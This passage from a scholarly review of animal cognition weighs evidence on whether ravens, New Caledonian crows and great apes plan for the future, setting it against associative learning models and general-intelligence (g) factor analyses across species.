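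An urge to hide things could explain why the ravens kept the right object after choosing it, but not why they chose it, because they could have hidden the useless ones instead. Scarf and colleagues note that in every ape study some animals chose the correct tool and then failed to bring it back. Ravens may avoid this mistake because they are used to hiding things and returning to them, in which case their high scores are partly due to caching and do not show that they plan as well as apes. A raven might also store an object that has often brought it food, such as the stone, as if it were food. It would then be extending its food caching to a new item.

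A comparison with jackdaws helps test whether food storing is responsible. Jacobs, Osvath and colleagues (2013), in *Object caching in corvids*, gave captive ravens, jackdaws and New Caledonian crows the same set of unfamiliar objects next to food. All three species hid some of the objects. Ravens hid objects most, while jackdaws, which rarely store food, hid them about as much as the crows, which store food moderately. But Jacobs (2017), in *On the origins of physical cognition in corvids*, summarises the same results as showing similar rates for ravens and jackdaws.

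Jacobs and colleagues suggest that corvids may hide objects as exploration or play rather than as a by-product of food storing. On either account, a corvid can hide objects without storing much food. Their suggestion weakens the claim that the ravens succeeded by using a food-storing specialisation. But if corvids in general tend to hide objects, the ravens were already predisposed to save the stone, whatever the origin of that tendency.

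Tool use and bartering may be different domains, as there is some evidence that they make different demands. Some of Dufour and Sterck's chimpanzees saved a hook, but the group failed at exchange. The hook task involves equipment that always works in the same way, while exchange requires a person who is willing to trade.

For the ravens, however, the two tasks differed mainly in the final step, which they had already practised in training. The results therefore show that the ravens could apply one kind of preparation to two uses, but do not show that they could plan in two clearly different domains.

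A more demanding test would require a different kind of preparation. For example, a raven might have to open a shutter in the evening to get into a sheltered compartment the next morning. It would not have to pick up or hide anything, and the reward would not be food. If the birds that saved stones also opened the shutter without long training, it would be much harder to explain both results by a specialised ability.

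An observation of a zoo chimpanzee comes closer to this than the experiments do. Kabadayi describes a male in Sweden that piled up stones hours before visitors arrived and then threw the stones at them. Later he also hid stones under covers he had made, so that he could catch people unprepared. His goal was not food, and nobody had trained him to do it. But he is only one animal, and the researchers could not control what he had learned from earlier encounters with visitors.

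A few animals can be enough to show that an ability exists in a species. Each of the five ravens chose the right object significantly more often than chance in every test it took, so the result does not depend on one exceptional bird.

The claim about generality has less support, because it requires the same bird to succeed with both the tool (a stone) and the token (a cap). Three ravens took both versions of the 15-minute test, but only two, Rickard and Juno, took both versions of the other experiments, and they did well in all of them. The evidence that a raven can save both a tool and a token overnight therefore comes from two birds, both raised by people and used to experiments.

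Groups this small also cannot show that ravens do as well as apes or better. Kabadayi and Osvath report that the ravens did better than apes at bartering and better than four-year-old children in a comparable task. But the ravens chose from a tray held out to them, while some of the apes had to find the right object on a floor. The children in the studies that Scarf and colleagues reviewed had only one trial each.

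### New Caledonian crows and a choice between useful tools

In the raven tests, only one object on the tray had ever been useful, so a bird could succeed by always choosing it. Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) ruled out this strategy in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* by offering several useful tools at once. This was the preregistered study that Clayton and Suddendorf designed together.

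The crows first learned to use three tools, each with its own apparatus. They used a stick to push or pull meat out of a tube, a stone to make a platform collapse, and a hook, dropped into a slot, to operate a food dispenser. The birds then learned the order of events in a trial. A crow saw a baited apparatus for one minute, then moved to the next compartment, where the apparatus was out of sight. Five minutes later, it could choose one of five objects: the stick, the stone, the hook, a ball or a small piece of apple. Ten minutes after choosing, it could return to the apparatus.

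During this training, the apparatus was always the tube. In some trials it held meat, which the crows preferred to apple, so the best choice was the stick. In others it held apple and one of the five objects was meat, so the best choice was to take the meat immediately. The crows needed about 22 trials on average to learn this.

In the test, the crows saw the platform and the dispenser in alternating trials, instead of the tube. They now needed the stone or the hook. They would have failed if they had chosen the stick, which had brought them the most food in training, or the tool that had worked on the previous trial.

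Of the nine crows that started, three did not learn to use the tools well enough and two did not learn the sequence. Among the four that reached the test, Neptune chose correctly in 9 of 10 trials, Triton and Uranus in 7, and Saturn in 3. With five objects to choose from, the probability of getting at least seven right by guessing is

P(X ≥ 7) = Σ C(10, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8¹⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.0009, for k from 7 to 10

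Here X is the number of correct choices and C(10, k) is the number of ways to get k of the 10 trials right. Boeckle and colleagues worried that the crows might have learned to ignore the ball and the apple, which would leave three real options. The probability of seven correct guesses would then be about 0.02, so the three successful birds would still have performed above chance.

This is better evidence than the raven tests provide that the animals matched their choice to a particular problem. But the crows knew which tool went with which apparatus, so a crow that remembered seeing the platform could have chosen the stone without expecting to see the platform again. Boeckle and colleagues consider associative learning unlikely but cannot completely rule it out. They suggest an experiment in which the crow watches someone remove or destroy the apparatus before it chooses. A crow that is planning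 should then take the apple, because the tool would be useless.

These crows use tools naturally, so the study is less informative than the raven study about how general planning is. The test may have engaged an ability that evolved for choosing the right tool for an upcoming task. Jacobs and colleagues found that these crows prefer to cache stick-like objects, whereas ravens and jackdaws prefer rounder ones, which suggests that the crows' interest in objects has adapted to tool use.

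Boeckle and colleagues reply that the tools in their test were new to the species or the population. Nobody has seen wild New Caledonian crows use stones as tools. Some populations make hooks, but not the one these birds came from, and in the test the crows only dropped the hook into a machine. The birds also chose the stone when they needed it, even though the species favours sticks.

This shows that the crows' ability extends to tools they do not use in the forest, but not that it extends beyond tools. An ability that evolved for choosing between sticks could also work with stones. The stone is a new tool for a crow, but saving a tool for later is probably not a new kind of problem.

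The ravens' success therefore cannot fill the gap in the crow study, because the two species may have solved their tasks in different ways. Giving the crow test to jackdaws would be more useful, because they rarely store food and do not regularly use tools. If jackdaws chose the stone after seeing the platform and the hook after seeing the dispenser, but took the apple when the apparatus had been destroyed, neither food storing nor natural tool use would easily explain their success.

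## General learning as an alternative to general planning

A raven that saves both a stone and a bottle cap has an ability that applies to more than one kind of object, but that ability may be learning rather than planning. When an object regularly leads to food, most animals come to value the object itself, whether it is a stone, a cap or a hook. An animal that learns well could therefore pass many unnatural tests without representing a future event in any of them.

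This process is conditioned reinforcement, and animal trainers depend on it. Lind gives the example of a rabbit that has often heard a click just before getting food. The click becomes rewarding in itself, and the rabbit will learn new behaviour that produces only a click.

### How an object gains value

Lind's mathematical model of this process breaks behaviour into steps. In each step an animal perceives a stimulus S, performs a behaviour B and then perceives a new stimulus S′. For the ravens' tool task, the steps are:

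stone → take stone → apparatus → insert stone → food

Some stimuli, such as food, have a fixed inborn value, u. The animal learns two other values from experience. One, v, is the value of performing a particular behaviour towards a particular stimulus, such as taking the stone. The other, w, is the value that a stimulus has gained from whatever usually follows it. Both change after each step:

Δv(S→B) = α[u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S→B)]

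Δw(S) = α[u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

The sum u(S′) + w(S′) is the total value of what the animal has just reached. Each experience closes a fraction α, the learning rate, of the gap between that total and the stored value.

These updates carry value backwards from the food. The first time a raven inserts the stone and gets food, both the apparatus and inserting the stone gain value. Taking the stone gains nothing yet, because it led only to an apparatus that had no value at the time. On the next trial the apparatus has some value, so the stone and taking it both gain a little. After enough trials the stone has nearly as much value as the food.

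A further equation turns values into choices. The probability that the animal performs behaviour B is

Pr(S→B) = exp[βv(S→B)] / Σ exp[βv(S→B′)]

where the sum covers every behaviour B′ open to the animal. If β is 0, the animal chooses at random. If β is large, it nearly always does whatever has the highest value.

These equations don't refer to tools, food storage or any other subject, so the same process works for stones and caps. But w is a single number for each stimulus, with no information about what will happen, where or when. A simulated raven that takes the stone is therefore not planning in the sense of acting to bring about an outcome it represents.

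The following example is an illustration and does not use Lind's parameters. Suppose the food from the apparatus is worth 10, and an object's value starts at 0 and moves 10% of the remaining way to 10 on each rewarded trial. For simplicity, the value passes straight from the food to the object. After n trials the object is worth

w = 10 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

This gives 4.1 (41% of the food's value) after the ravens' 5 practice trials with the stone and about 9.7 (97%) after their 35 with the cap.

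Suppose the animal can choose between the object and a small piece of food worth 3. The object becomes more attractive than the food between the third trial, after which it is worth 2.7, and the fourth, after which it is worth 3.4. If the value of taking each item equals the item's value and β is 1, the animal takes the object 75% of the time after 5 trials and more than 99% of the time after 35. It is only taking the item it values more, though it seems to be controlling an impulse to eat. Lind points out that great tits and shore crabs also learn to reject poor prey when better prey is plentiful.

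### What the simulations reproduced

Lind ran 500 simulated animals through the ape experiments of Mulcahy and Call and the raven experiments of Kabadayi and Osvath. He set α to 0.2, β to 1, the main reward's value to 6 and the small reward's value to 2. Unlike the researchers who modelled food-caching birds, he used the same learning parameters for every experiment, which makes a good match with the real animals' results more impressive.

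Like the real apes, the simulated apes improved over the two experiments with a tube and did worse when the tool changed to a hook. The simulated ravens usually chose the right object, did so less often when the tray also held food, and chose it almost every time when they could use it immediately. Lind then removed w from the model, leaving a version of the Rescorla–Wagner rule applied to actions. Without w, the simulated animals never learned to take the tool and increasingly took the small reward. Learning can therefore explain the results only if objects themselves gain value.

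The simulation matches the real ravens less closely in some places than this summary suggests. With the cap, the simulated ravens almost never took the small reward, but the real ravens took it in about 27% of trials. The real birds also resisted it about equally often with the stone and with the cap, although they had practised much more with the cap. Lind acknowledges that their performance fell further than the model's.

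Lind also attributes the ravens' better scores partly to more practice. The ravens did have more practice with the cap, but by his count they had at least 8 practice trials with the stone, while the apes had at least 11 with the tube. The ravens also had the advantage of having handled the useless objects beforehand and learned that these brought no food. The raven study did not report exactly how much they learned from this, so Lind assumed five unrewarded experiences.

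The model fits worst for the control experiment in which apes got food for bringing a tool back, without having to use it. Mulcahy and Call reasoned that if the apes had simply learned to carry tools for food, they should have done as well as before. The apes brought the right tool on only 2 of 16 trials, fewer than the model predicted. Lind replies that the delay between picking up the tool and getting food may have obscured the connection, and that a larger penalty for carrying the tool would improve the fit. Both suggestions are reasonable, but he made them after seeing the result.

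The simulations concern which object an animal chooses. Lind assumed that the animals already knew how to hold objects and move between rooms, so the model does not explain why a raven keeps a stone for 15 minutes and brings it back.

### The exchange over the ravens

The dispute began soon after the raven study appeared in 2017. Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Thomas Suddendorf objected that the results had simpler explanations than flexible planning. Taylor told Gizmodo that the birds had learned to associate both the tool and the token with food. Critics also objected that the same event followed every choice, so the birds never had to work out which problem was coming.

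Osvath and Tomas Persson had accepted a similar point about apes four years earlier in *Great apes can defer exchange*. Those apes had far less training with their token than the ravens had with the cap, so the concern applies even more strongly to the ravens.

Osvath and Kabadayi replied in *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly* (2018). According to Lind, they count a decision as flexible planning if it concerns a future the animal cannot currently perceive, in a kind of task for which it has no predisposition. Lind's simulated ravens meet this definition because they take a stone that will bring food they cannot yet see. But Kabadayi and Osvath's original paper listed mentally representing a distant event among the skills that human planning requires. If planning requires such a representation, choosing the stone is not enough to demonstrate planning.

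Hampton (2019) concluded in *Parallel overinterpretation of behavior of apes and corvids* that the raven study "does not demonstrate planning in ravens", and he asked for experiments that explicitly test other explanations. His criticism is of the evidence and is compatible with ravens being able to plan.

Kabadayi and Osvath argue that in their first trials the ravens could not have formed a habit of saving the stone or cap, because they had never saved either one before. But the simulated ravens also chose well at the start of the test, because the stone and cap had already gained value and the useless objects had lost it.

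The effect of delay is harder to explain by learned value. The ravens preferred the stone and cap more strongly when the wait was short, which Kabadayi and Osvath treat as evidence that the birds considered the objects' future use.

That argument assumes that an object's learned value stays the same whatever the delay. In Lind's simulations the value changes with the delay, because an animal that uses the object immediately is rewarded each time it chooses correctly, while a delay leaves some correct choices unrewarded at the time. The birds also did the short-wait version last, after more rewarded practice, so they might have improved even if the delay had stayed the same.

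All seven of their first choices in that version were correct, but this does not rule out gradual learning. If the birds had still been choosing the right object about 73% of the time, as they did with the longer wait, they would have had about a 12% chance of getting all seven right. A better test would give half the birds the short wait first. If their choices changed as soon as they learned that the wait had changed, before any further reward, that would be good evidence that they took the delay into account.

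### Tests that could separate learning from planning

A test can distinguish general learning from general planning if an object's past value favours one choice and the coming situation favours another. The table compares an animal that chooses by learned value alone, as in Lind's model, with one that plans.

| Situation | Choice by learned value | Choice by planning |
|---|---|---|
| Two tools have earned equal amounts of food, but only one suits the coming task | Either tool | The tool that suits the task |
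| The animal already has the one tool it needs and can choose again | Another copy of the tool | Something else it wants, such as food |
| The animal has just eaten its fill of the food that the tool provides | Still the tool, at first | Something that will bring a different food |
| Either of two tasks may come, and the animal can take two objects | The two most valued objects | One tool for each task |
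| The animal has seen how a new tool works but has never got food with it | No preference for the tool | The new tool |

Taylor said that the raven study lacked a control in which the birds chose again when they already had a tool. This control would be easy to add, but a raven that already had a stone might reasonably take a spare in case it lost the first.

The test in which an animal is offered a food it no longer wants uses the same logic as the experiments in which jays filled up on one food before caching. Lind's model does not cover the jay experiments because it cannot represent hunger for a particular food. He recommends testing animals without rewards, so that they cannot learn the right answer during the test.

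A test of whether a bird can prepare for two possible tasks needs a further control, because a bird that takes both a stone and a hook may just like both. The evidence for preparation would be stronger if the bird took one of each when either machine might arrive, but two stones when it knew it would need two.

A study of children provides direct evidence that learned value can produce success in a planning test. Boeckle and colleagues describe the 2018 study, in which children saw a problem and then chose between two objects. The children valued both objects highly, but only one would solve the problem. Children under five chose at chance, although they could clearly remember the problem. In a standard test, where only one object has any value, children of this age could succeed without thinking ahead.

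Three of the four New Caledonian crows passed a similar test, in which choosing by past reward alone would have led them to the wrong tool. Their scores did not improve over the ten trials, so there is no sign that they learned which tool to choose during the test. However, four birds are too few to rule out some learning.

Lind's published model cannot explain this result, but a modified version might, if the memory of an apparatus could prompt a crow to take the matching tool. The memory would have to last for five minutes with the apparatus out of sight.

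One crow's results suggest that choosing for later is a separate difficulty from working out a series of steps. *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems* reports on tests of preplanning (forming a plan before starting to move) in which a bird uses one tool to get another. Saturn, the crow that failed the test with the delay, made no errors in 20 trials. Triton did well in both.

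An animal that fails a planning test may still be able to plan, because people fail such tests too. Martin-Ordas (2020), in *What Human Planning Can Tell Us About Animal Planning*, gave children and adults a container sealed with foil. They needed one tool to pierce the foil and a hook to lift out the reward. When the tools were in another room, only 27% of the adults took exactly the two they needed before starting, compared with 67% when everything was in the same room. All the adults got the reward in the end. She suggests that some of them saved mental effort by dealing with one step at a time, which an ape might also do when a mistake only means making another trip.

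Researchers can also limit the role of training by asking an animal an unexpected question, as some memory studies do. Zentall describes pigeons that learned to peck a red light if they had just been fed and a green one if they had not. The lights then appeared after some trials of a separate task, when the pigeons had no reason to expect them. The pigeons pecked the correct light more than 66% of the time, and more than 80% when the outcome had contradicted what they had learned to expect. A planning test could similarly give an animal an unexpected chance to prepare, as Raby's breakfast study did when the jays suddenly had nuts to store.

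### Whether apes remember the order of events

Lind and his colleagues have also looked for a memory limit that would make some kinds of planning impossible for animals. In *Memory for stimulus sequences*, Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist (2017) compiled 108 experiments on 14 species of birds and mammals. The animals often confused a red light followed by a green one with the reverse order, or with two green lights, and some still did so after thousands of trials. One explanation is that each stimulus leaves a memory trace that fades, so the animal remembers roughly what it saw but not the exact order.

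No one had explicitly tested this explanation in great apes, so Lind, Vinken and colleagues tested bonobos in *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes* (2023). In one experiment, two bonobos saw a blue or yellow square and then had to pick the matching colour. With no delay, they were right 85% and 88% of the time, but after 10 seconds they did no better than chance.

In another experiment, four bonobos saw two colours, one after the other. They had to press one button if the colours came in a particular order, such as yellow then blue, and a different button if the order was reversed or the same colour appeared twice. After an average of 2,370 trials, they still performed close to chance. Five students given the same task were right about 79% of the time after an average of 22 trials.

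One bonobo, Kanzi, scored between 61% and 63% on every sequence over the whole experiment, which is better than chance. But after each mistake the computer repeated the same sequence until the animal got it right, and the scores include these repeats. An animal that guessed on each new sequence and switched buttons after every mistake would score 67%, so Kanzi's results do not show that he remembered the order.

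The study gives good evidence that bonobos find this task very hard, but not that fading traces are the reason. Lind and colleagues tested that explanation by varying how long each of two pictures stayed on the screen, but the two bonobos' choices did not vary as it predicts.

Monkeys can also use some information about order. *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* describes a task in which trained monkeys saw five photographs one after another and then picked the earlier of two. This result is compatible with the fading-trace explanation, since the monkeys might choose the picture with the fainter memory trace. But it shows that an animal may get useful information about order without storing an exact sequence.

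The consequences for planning are less clear. Stockholm University's *The sense of order distinguishes humans from other animals* (2023) presents the bonobo results as support for the view that memory for sequences evolved during human prehistory and is necessary for human planning. A person planning a complicated meal needs to remember many steps in order, but an ape that saves a tool for the next morning only needs to connect the tool with the task. It can keep that connection in long-term memory, which Lind and colleagues agree animals have.

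The bonobos' short memory for colours also makes the crow result harder to explain by learning, because the crows would have had to remember the apparatus for much longer than the bonobos remembered colours. The two memories may be different, since the colours were arbitrary and the crows had used the platform to get food. But if animals can remember a meaningful object for that long, the bonobos' failure to remember colours is weak evidence about what they could remember when preparing for a familiar task.

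Even a task with several steps may not require an animal to remember their order. A chimpanzee that brings a stick and a probe to an underground termite nest has to make a hole with the stick before it can use the probe, but the unbroken ground can prompt it to use the stick, and the finished hole can prompt it to use the probe.

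## Whether abilities vary together across individuals and species

Most of the planning experiments gave a few animals one or two tasks. Another approach is to give many animals a wide range of tasks and compare their scores. If one general ability underlies many skills, individuals and species that do well on one task should tend to do well on the others. An animal's score on one task should be a poor guide to its other scores if each skill has its own specialised mechanism.

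### How a g factor summarises test scores

In the early twentieth century the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on some cognitive tests usually did well on others. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations a positive manifold. They summarise it with a g factor, which gives each individual a single score that captures as much as possible of what the tests have in common. In human studies, g typically accounts for about 40% of the variation in performance.

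The scores in this table are invented. Five apes take four tasks, each marked out of 10.

| Ape | Finding hidden food | Reaching round a barrier | Choosing the larger amount | Following moved cups | g score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 1.7 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 1.5 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 0.1 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 4 | 6 | −1.1 |
| E | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | −2.2 |

All six correlations between pairs of tasks are positive. The highest is 0.9, between finding hidden food and choosing the larger amount, and the lowest is 0.2, between choosing the larger amount and following moved cups.

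To get the last column, one first rescales the scores so that every task has a mean of 0 and the same spread. A method called principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the rescaled scores, z, that varies most from ape to ape:

g = 0.59z₁ + 0.52z₂ + 0.51z₃ + 0.34z₄

The tasks are in the same order as in the table. Following moved cups has the smallest weight because it correlates least with the rest. In this example, g accounts for 69% of the variation in the four sets of scores.

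According to *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, a g factor is a feature of a population and does not measure how general an individual's ability is. Ape E has the lowest g score, but its abilities are no narrower than ape A's. If all five apes planned equally well in every domain, their planning scores would not differ, and no factor would appear, however general the ability was.

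### General factors in rodents and primates

Burkart and colleagues find that the evidence for a general factor (g) within a species is strongest in rodents, where it usually explains 30 to 40% of the variation. Many of the studies used the same five tasks for mice: learning to fear a signal, learning to avoid something unpleasant, telling smells apart, and finding their way through two kinds of maze. Mice with high g scores also tended to have better working memory and selective attention, and in one study they did better on tests of reasoning. Training working memory raised the mice's g scores. However, one study of 60 mice found no general factor.

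There are fewer studies of primates. In one, a factor explained 48% of the variation in how 30 rhesus macaques performed on six tasks. Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009), in *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, reported a general factor in 22 cotton-top tamarins tested on 11 tasks.

Two large studies of chimpanzees produced conflicting results, although they used much the same tasks. Esther Herrmann and her colleagues analysed the performance of 106 chimpanzees and found one factor for spatial tasks and another for a mixture of physical and social tasks, but no general factor. William Hopkins and his colleagues found a general factor in 99 chimpanzees, and the results held when they retested 86 of the animals two years later.

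The choice of statistical method can affect such results. In the Hopkins data, g seemed to be absent when the researchers rotated the factors, a procedure that makes each factor depend more clearly on particular tasks, but it was present without rotation. Herrmann's group also found no single factor in 105 two-year-old children, although g is better established in humans than in any other species. Their failure to find one in chimpanzees is therefore weak evidence that chimpanzees lack g.

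Researchers comparing species look for a different factor, which Burkart and colleagues write as G. In 2006, Robert Deaner and his colleagues combined published results on nine kinds of laboratory problem for 24 groups of primates. A single factor correctly predicted 85% of the rankings. Another analysis, of 62 primate species, used published reports of innovation, social learning, tool use, deception and the extraction of hidden food. One factor explained 65% of the variation.

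Lefebvre (2013), in *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission*, notes that chimpanzees account for 60% of recorded primate innovations. Counts of published reports could favour the animals that researchers watch most, but chimpanzees remain far above the primate average after a correction for research effort, and innovation rates also correlate with results from captive experiments.

### Seven primate species and four domains

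Amici, Barney and colleagues (2012), in *A Modular Mind?*, reached a different conclusion. They analysed the scores of 99 individual animals: chimpanzees, bonobos, orangutans, gorillas, spider monkeys, capuchin monkeys and long-tailed macaques. The 17 tasks came from four domains:

- Inhibition (five tasks), such as reaching round a transparent panel instead of straight at the food, or waiting for a larger reward.
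- Memory (two tasks), finding food under one of three cups after 30 seconds or 30 minutes.
- Transposition (four tasks), finding food after an experimenter had switched the cups around.
- Support (six tasks), pulling the cloth or string that would bring the food.

The researchers assumed that each score reflected an underlying level of performance, which their best model divided into three parts:

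performance = species effect + species-by-domain effect + error

The species effect raises or lowers a species' performance in every domain, so it acts as the general factor in this model. The species-by-domain effect allows for a species doing better in one domain than its performance elsewhere would predict. Each accounted for 17% of the variation, and the remaining 66% was error. Consistent differences between individuals of the same species accounted for less than 4% when added to the model.

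Models without the species-by-domain effect fitted the data poorly, so Amici and colleagues conclude that a single factor cannot explain the results. Spider monkeys, for example, did unusually well at choosing the right cloth or string, and orangutans did unusually well at inhibition tasks. The great apes did not outperform the monkeys overall.

This is good evidence against a mind with only one general ability, but few defenders of general intelligence propose one. The species effect was as large as the species-by-domain effect, so the data fit a mixture of general and specialised abilities. Burkart and colleagues say the study found no evidence for g or G, but Amici and colleagues treat the species effect as a possible general factor. They cannot tell how much of this effect reflects general intelligence, because the tasks may have required some of the same skills, such as working memory.

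Burkart and colleagues suggest two reasons why the study might have missed a stronger general factor. Individual scores are noisy, especially when an animal has only three trials in a memory task, and the seven species may be too similar in general ability. Amici and colleagues repeated the analysis with species averages, which are less noisy, but the general factor still did not dominate. The species effect accounted for 24% of the variation and the species-by-domain effect for 32%. This makes noise a less likely explanation, but it doesn't address whether the species were too similar.

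The species-by-domain effect could also come partly from differences between experimenters. Four of the six experimenters collected data in only one domain, and different people tested different species. In an analysis of only the three monkey species, all tested by the same person, the effect was 13%. Experimenter differences are therefore unlikely to explain all of the effect, though this analysis included only three species.

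### How strong the correlations are

Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, combined 555 correlations between pairs of cognitive measures and found an average of 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287). They regard this as relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals. Squaring the average shows that scores on one task typically account for only about 3% of the variation among animals in scores on another.

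This may seem inconsistent with a g factor that explains 30 to 40% of the variation, but both can be true of the same data. If every pair of tasks has the same correlation, r, the first component of k tasks explains this share of the variation:

share = [1 + (k − 1)r] / k

If five tasks all correlate with one another at 0.185, the first factor explains 35% of the variance in scores. It would still explain 20% if the tasks were unrelated, because each task accounts for a fifth of the total variance. A g factor that explains 35% of the variance in a five-task battery may therefore reflect only a slight tendency for the same animals to do well across tasks.

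Small samples make the share of variation a factor explains harder to interpret, since principal component analysis also picks up correlations that arise by chance. One study in Burkart's review tested 11 bowerbirds on six tasks and reported a factor that explained 44% of the variation. With 11 animals, two unrelated tasks will show a correlation stronger than 0.3, positive or negative, more than a third of the time.

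### Ravens and apes on the same battery

In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020) adapted Herrmann's test battery for apes so that ravens could choose with their beaks. They tested eight hand-raised ravens at 4, 8, 12 and 16 months of age, though one bird stopped taking part during the second round. They compared the ravens' scores with those of chimpanzees and orangutans.

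| Type of task | What the ravens had to do | Ravens compared with the apes |
|---|---|---|
| Space | Remember where food was, or follow it as cups moved | Worse |
| Quantities | Choose the larger amount, including after an addition | Similar |
| Causality | Find food from a sound or a bump, or choose the cloth or string that would bring it | Slightly worse |
| Communication | Use a person's cues, or draw a person's attention to food | Slightly worse, or no significant difference |
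| Social learning | Copy a demonstrated way to open an apparatus | No significant difference |
| Theory of mind | Follow a person's gaze, or choose the cup a person was trying to reach | Similar |

The ravens' scores did not change significantly with age, so the birds already performed about as well at four months as they did later. Pika and colleagues take the results as support for general intelligence in ravens.

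Pika and colleagues report that the gap between ravens and apes depended significantly on the type of task, but the p-value for this interaction was 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The clearest difference was the ravens' weakness in spatial tasks, which is surprising in a bird that hides food and finds it again. However, most of these tasks involved following food under moving cups, which is unlike returning to a cache. The researchers also suggest that the ravens may have seen the experimenter as a competitor for the food.

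How the birds were raised and tested may also matter. Four parrot species performed at chance in most parts of a version of the same battery, despite earlier evidence of impressive abilities in parrots. Unlike the parrots, the ravens were tested by people who had raised them by hand.

Even if the ravens' average scores matched the apes' exactly, this would not establish a general ability, because two species could reach similar averages with different sets of specialised skills. To look for a g factor in ravens, researchers would have to test whether the birds that did well on some tasks also did well on the others, and eight birds are too few for that.

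### Why abilities can vary together without a general ability

An animal that is calm, hungry and interested in the apparatus may do well on every task. In marmosets and their relatives, for example, females have solved problems better than males, but they are also more motivated by food, and males spend more time watching for danger. When researchers accounted for whether the males were attending to the task, they did no worse than the females.

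Researchers have tested this explanation in mice. In one study of 43 mice, general activity, sensory and motor abilities, and direct measures of fear did not explain g. Mice with high g scores explored more, but drugs that reduced anxiety increased exploration without improving their scores. Burkart and colleagues report no comparable checks in the primate studies.

Abilities could also vary together because they depend on a shared learning process. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* raises the possibility that differences in associative learning affect performance on many tasks. Associative learning would then be a general ability, but Lind used it to reproduce the raven and ape results without planning. A g factor based on learning tasks therefore cannot distinguish general planning from general learning.

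Separate abilities can also become correlated as an animal grows up. Burkart and colleagues describe a model by Han van der Maas and his colleagues in which cognitive processes start out independent and then strengthen one another. For instance, a young ape with a good memory for places might find more objects to handle and so become better with tools. Adults with good memories would then tend to be good with tools, even though no single ability produced both skills.

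Across species, natural selection can also make abilities vary together. If life in large groups favours both better memory and better social skills, species that live in large groups may have both, even if the two evolved as separate modules. Burkart and colleagues reply that G correlates with brain size and with self-control, which they would not expect if G reflected only a collection of separate modules. This makes general processes more plausible, but the same selection pressures could also have enlarged the brain and improved self-control.

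A factor found within a species may not explain differences between species. For example, if the more attentive birds do better on every task in both jays and jackdaws, attention would produce a g factor in each species. But the two species could have the same average attention and differ only in their average memory for caches.

The absence of a correlation is also hard to interpret. Animals with the same general ability can become expert at different things, so their scores on those skills may not correlate. Tasks that supposedly measure one ability can also fail to correlate. Völter, Tinklenberg and colleagues looked at several measures of inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an immediate response, and found no clear pattern supporting a common ability. If tests of a single skill do not correlate, weak correlations between domains may reflect poor tests as much as specialised minds.

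### Whether the batteries test planning

Burkart and colleagues use a definition of human intelligence that includes planning, but the main animal studies were not designed to measure planning.

| Animals | What the researchers measured | Closest thing to planning |
|---|---|---|
| Mice, standard battery | Fear, avoidance, smells and mazes | Finding a way through a maze |
| Cotton-top tamarins | Mainly inhibition, memory, quantities and learning | Getting food out of a puzzle |
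| Chimpanzees in the Hopkins study | Space, quantities, causality and social skills | Using a tool |
| 24 groups of primates | Nine kinds of laboratory problem | Using a tool |
| 62 primate species | Published reports of five kinds of behaviour | Using a tool or deceiving others |
| Seven primate species | Inhibition, memory, transposition and support | Waiting for a larger reward |
| Ravens | Physical and social skills | Choosing a cloth or string that will bring food |

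None of the laboratory batteries required an animal to prepare for a later problem. Waiting for a larger reward comes closest, since an animal that saves a tool may also have to pass up food. But an animal can wait without preparing anything. Using a tool already at hand doesn't require foresight either, as the long-tailed macaques showed when they used tools readily but did not save them.

These results support a general planning ability only if planning depends on whatever g measures. That is plausible, because planning probably requires memory and attention, and both are related to g in mice. But an animal could have a good memory and sustained attention and still be unable to represent a future need.

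A general factor (g) does not guarantee that a species can plan. Rats and rhesus macaques both have one in the studies that Burkart and colleagues review, yet both appear to fail tests of providing for a need they do not currently have, though those failures may be due to the tests. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024) extends the evidence for general factors to another bird, but this adds little to the case that birds plan.

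*Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?* recommends comparing specific, measurable capacities instead of general intelligence. For planning, this would mean giving the same animals several planning tasks, such as saving a tool, storing food for a predictable shortage and choosing a route, along with ordinary tests of learning and memory. The question would be whether the planning scores still correlated after allowing for general performance:

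r(xy, allowing for g) = (r_xy − r_xg × r_yg) / √[(1 − r_xg²)(1 − r_yg²)]

If two planning tasks correlate at 0.4 with each other, and each correlates at 0.5 with g, a measure of general performance taken from the other tests, then the partial correlation between the planning tasks after controlling for g is 0.2. That would suggest that the two tasks share something beyond general performance, which might be planning. If they correlated at only 0.25 with each other, the partial correlation would be zero.

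Existing planning studies have included far too few animals to show whether abilities vary together across individuals. Reliably detecting a correlation of 0.2 would take nearly 200 animals, about twice as many as in either of the large chimpanzee studies.

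## What the resemblance between corvids and apes implies

Evolutionary history offers a different kind of evidence about planning. Corvids and great apes have passed similar tests although they are very distant relatives. Many researchers regard this as convergent evolution, the separate evolution of similar traits in lineages whose common ancestor lacked them. The argument has five steps:

1. Corvids and great apes plan in similar ways.
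2. Their last common ancestor could not plan.
3. Planning therefore evolved at least twice.
4. Both lineages faced similar problems, and these favoured planning.
5. Animals that face such problems therefore tend to evolve planning.

If corvids and apes plan alike and their last common ancestor could not plan, then planning evolved more than once. It is harder to show that similar problems caused planning to evolve in both groups, because two cases are weak evidence about causes.

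### Two accounts of the resemblance

Emery and Clayton (2004), in *The Mentality of Crows*, proposed that corvids and apes share a mental "tool kit" of causal reasoning, flexibility, imagination and prospection (thinking about the future). In their view, these abilities evolved separately in the two groups because both had to find perishable food scattered in space and time, and to keep track of relationships in large social groups. They concluded that similar minds had evolved on very different brains. An ape's neocortex has layers, while the corresponding parts of a crow's forebrain consist of clusters of cells.

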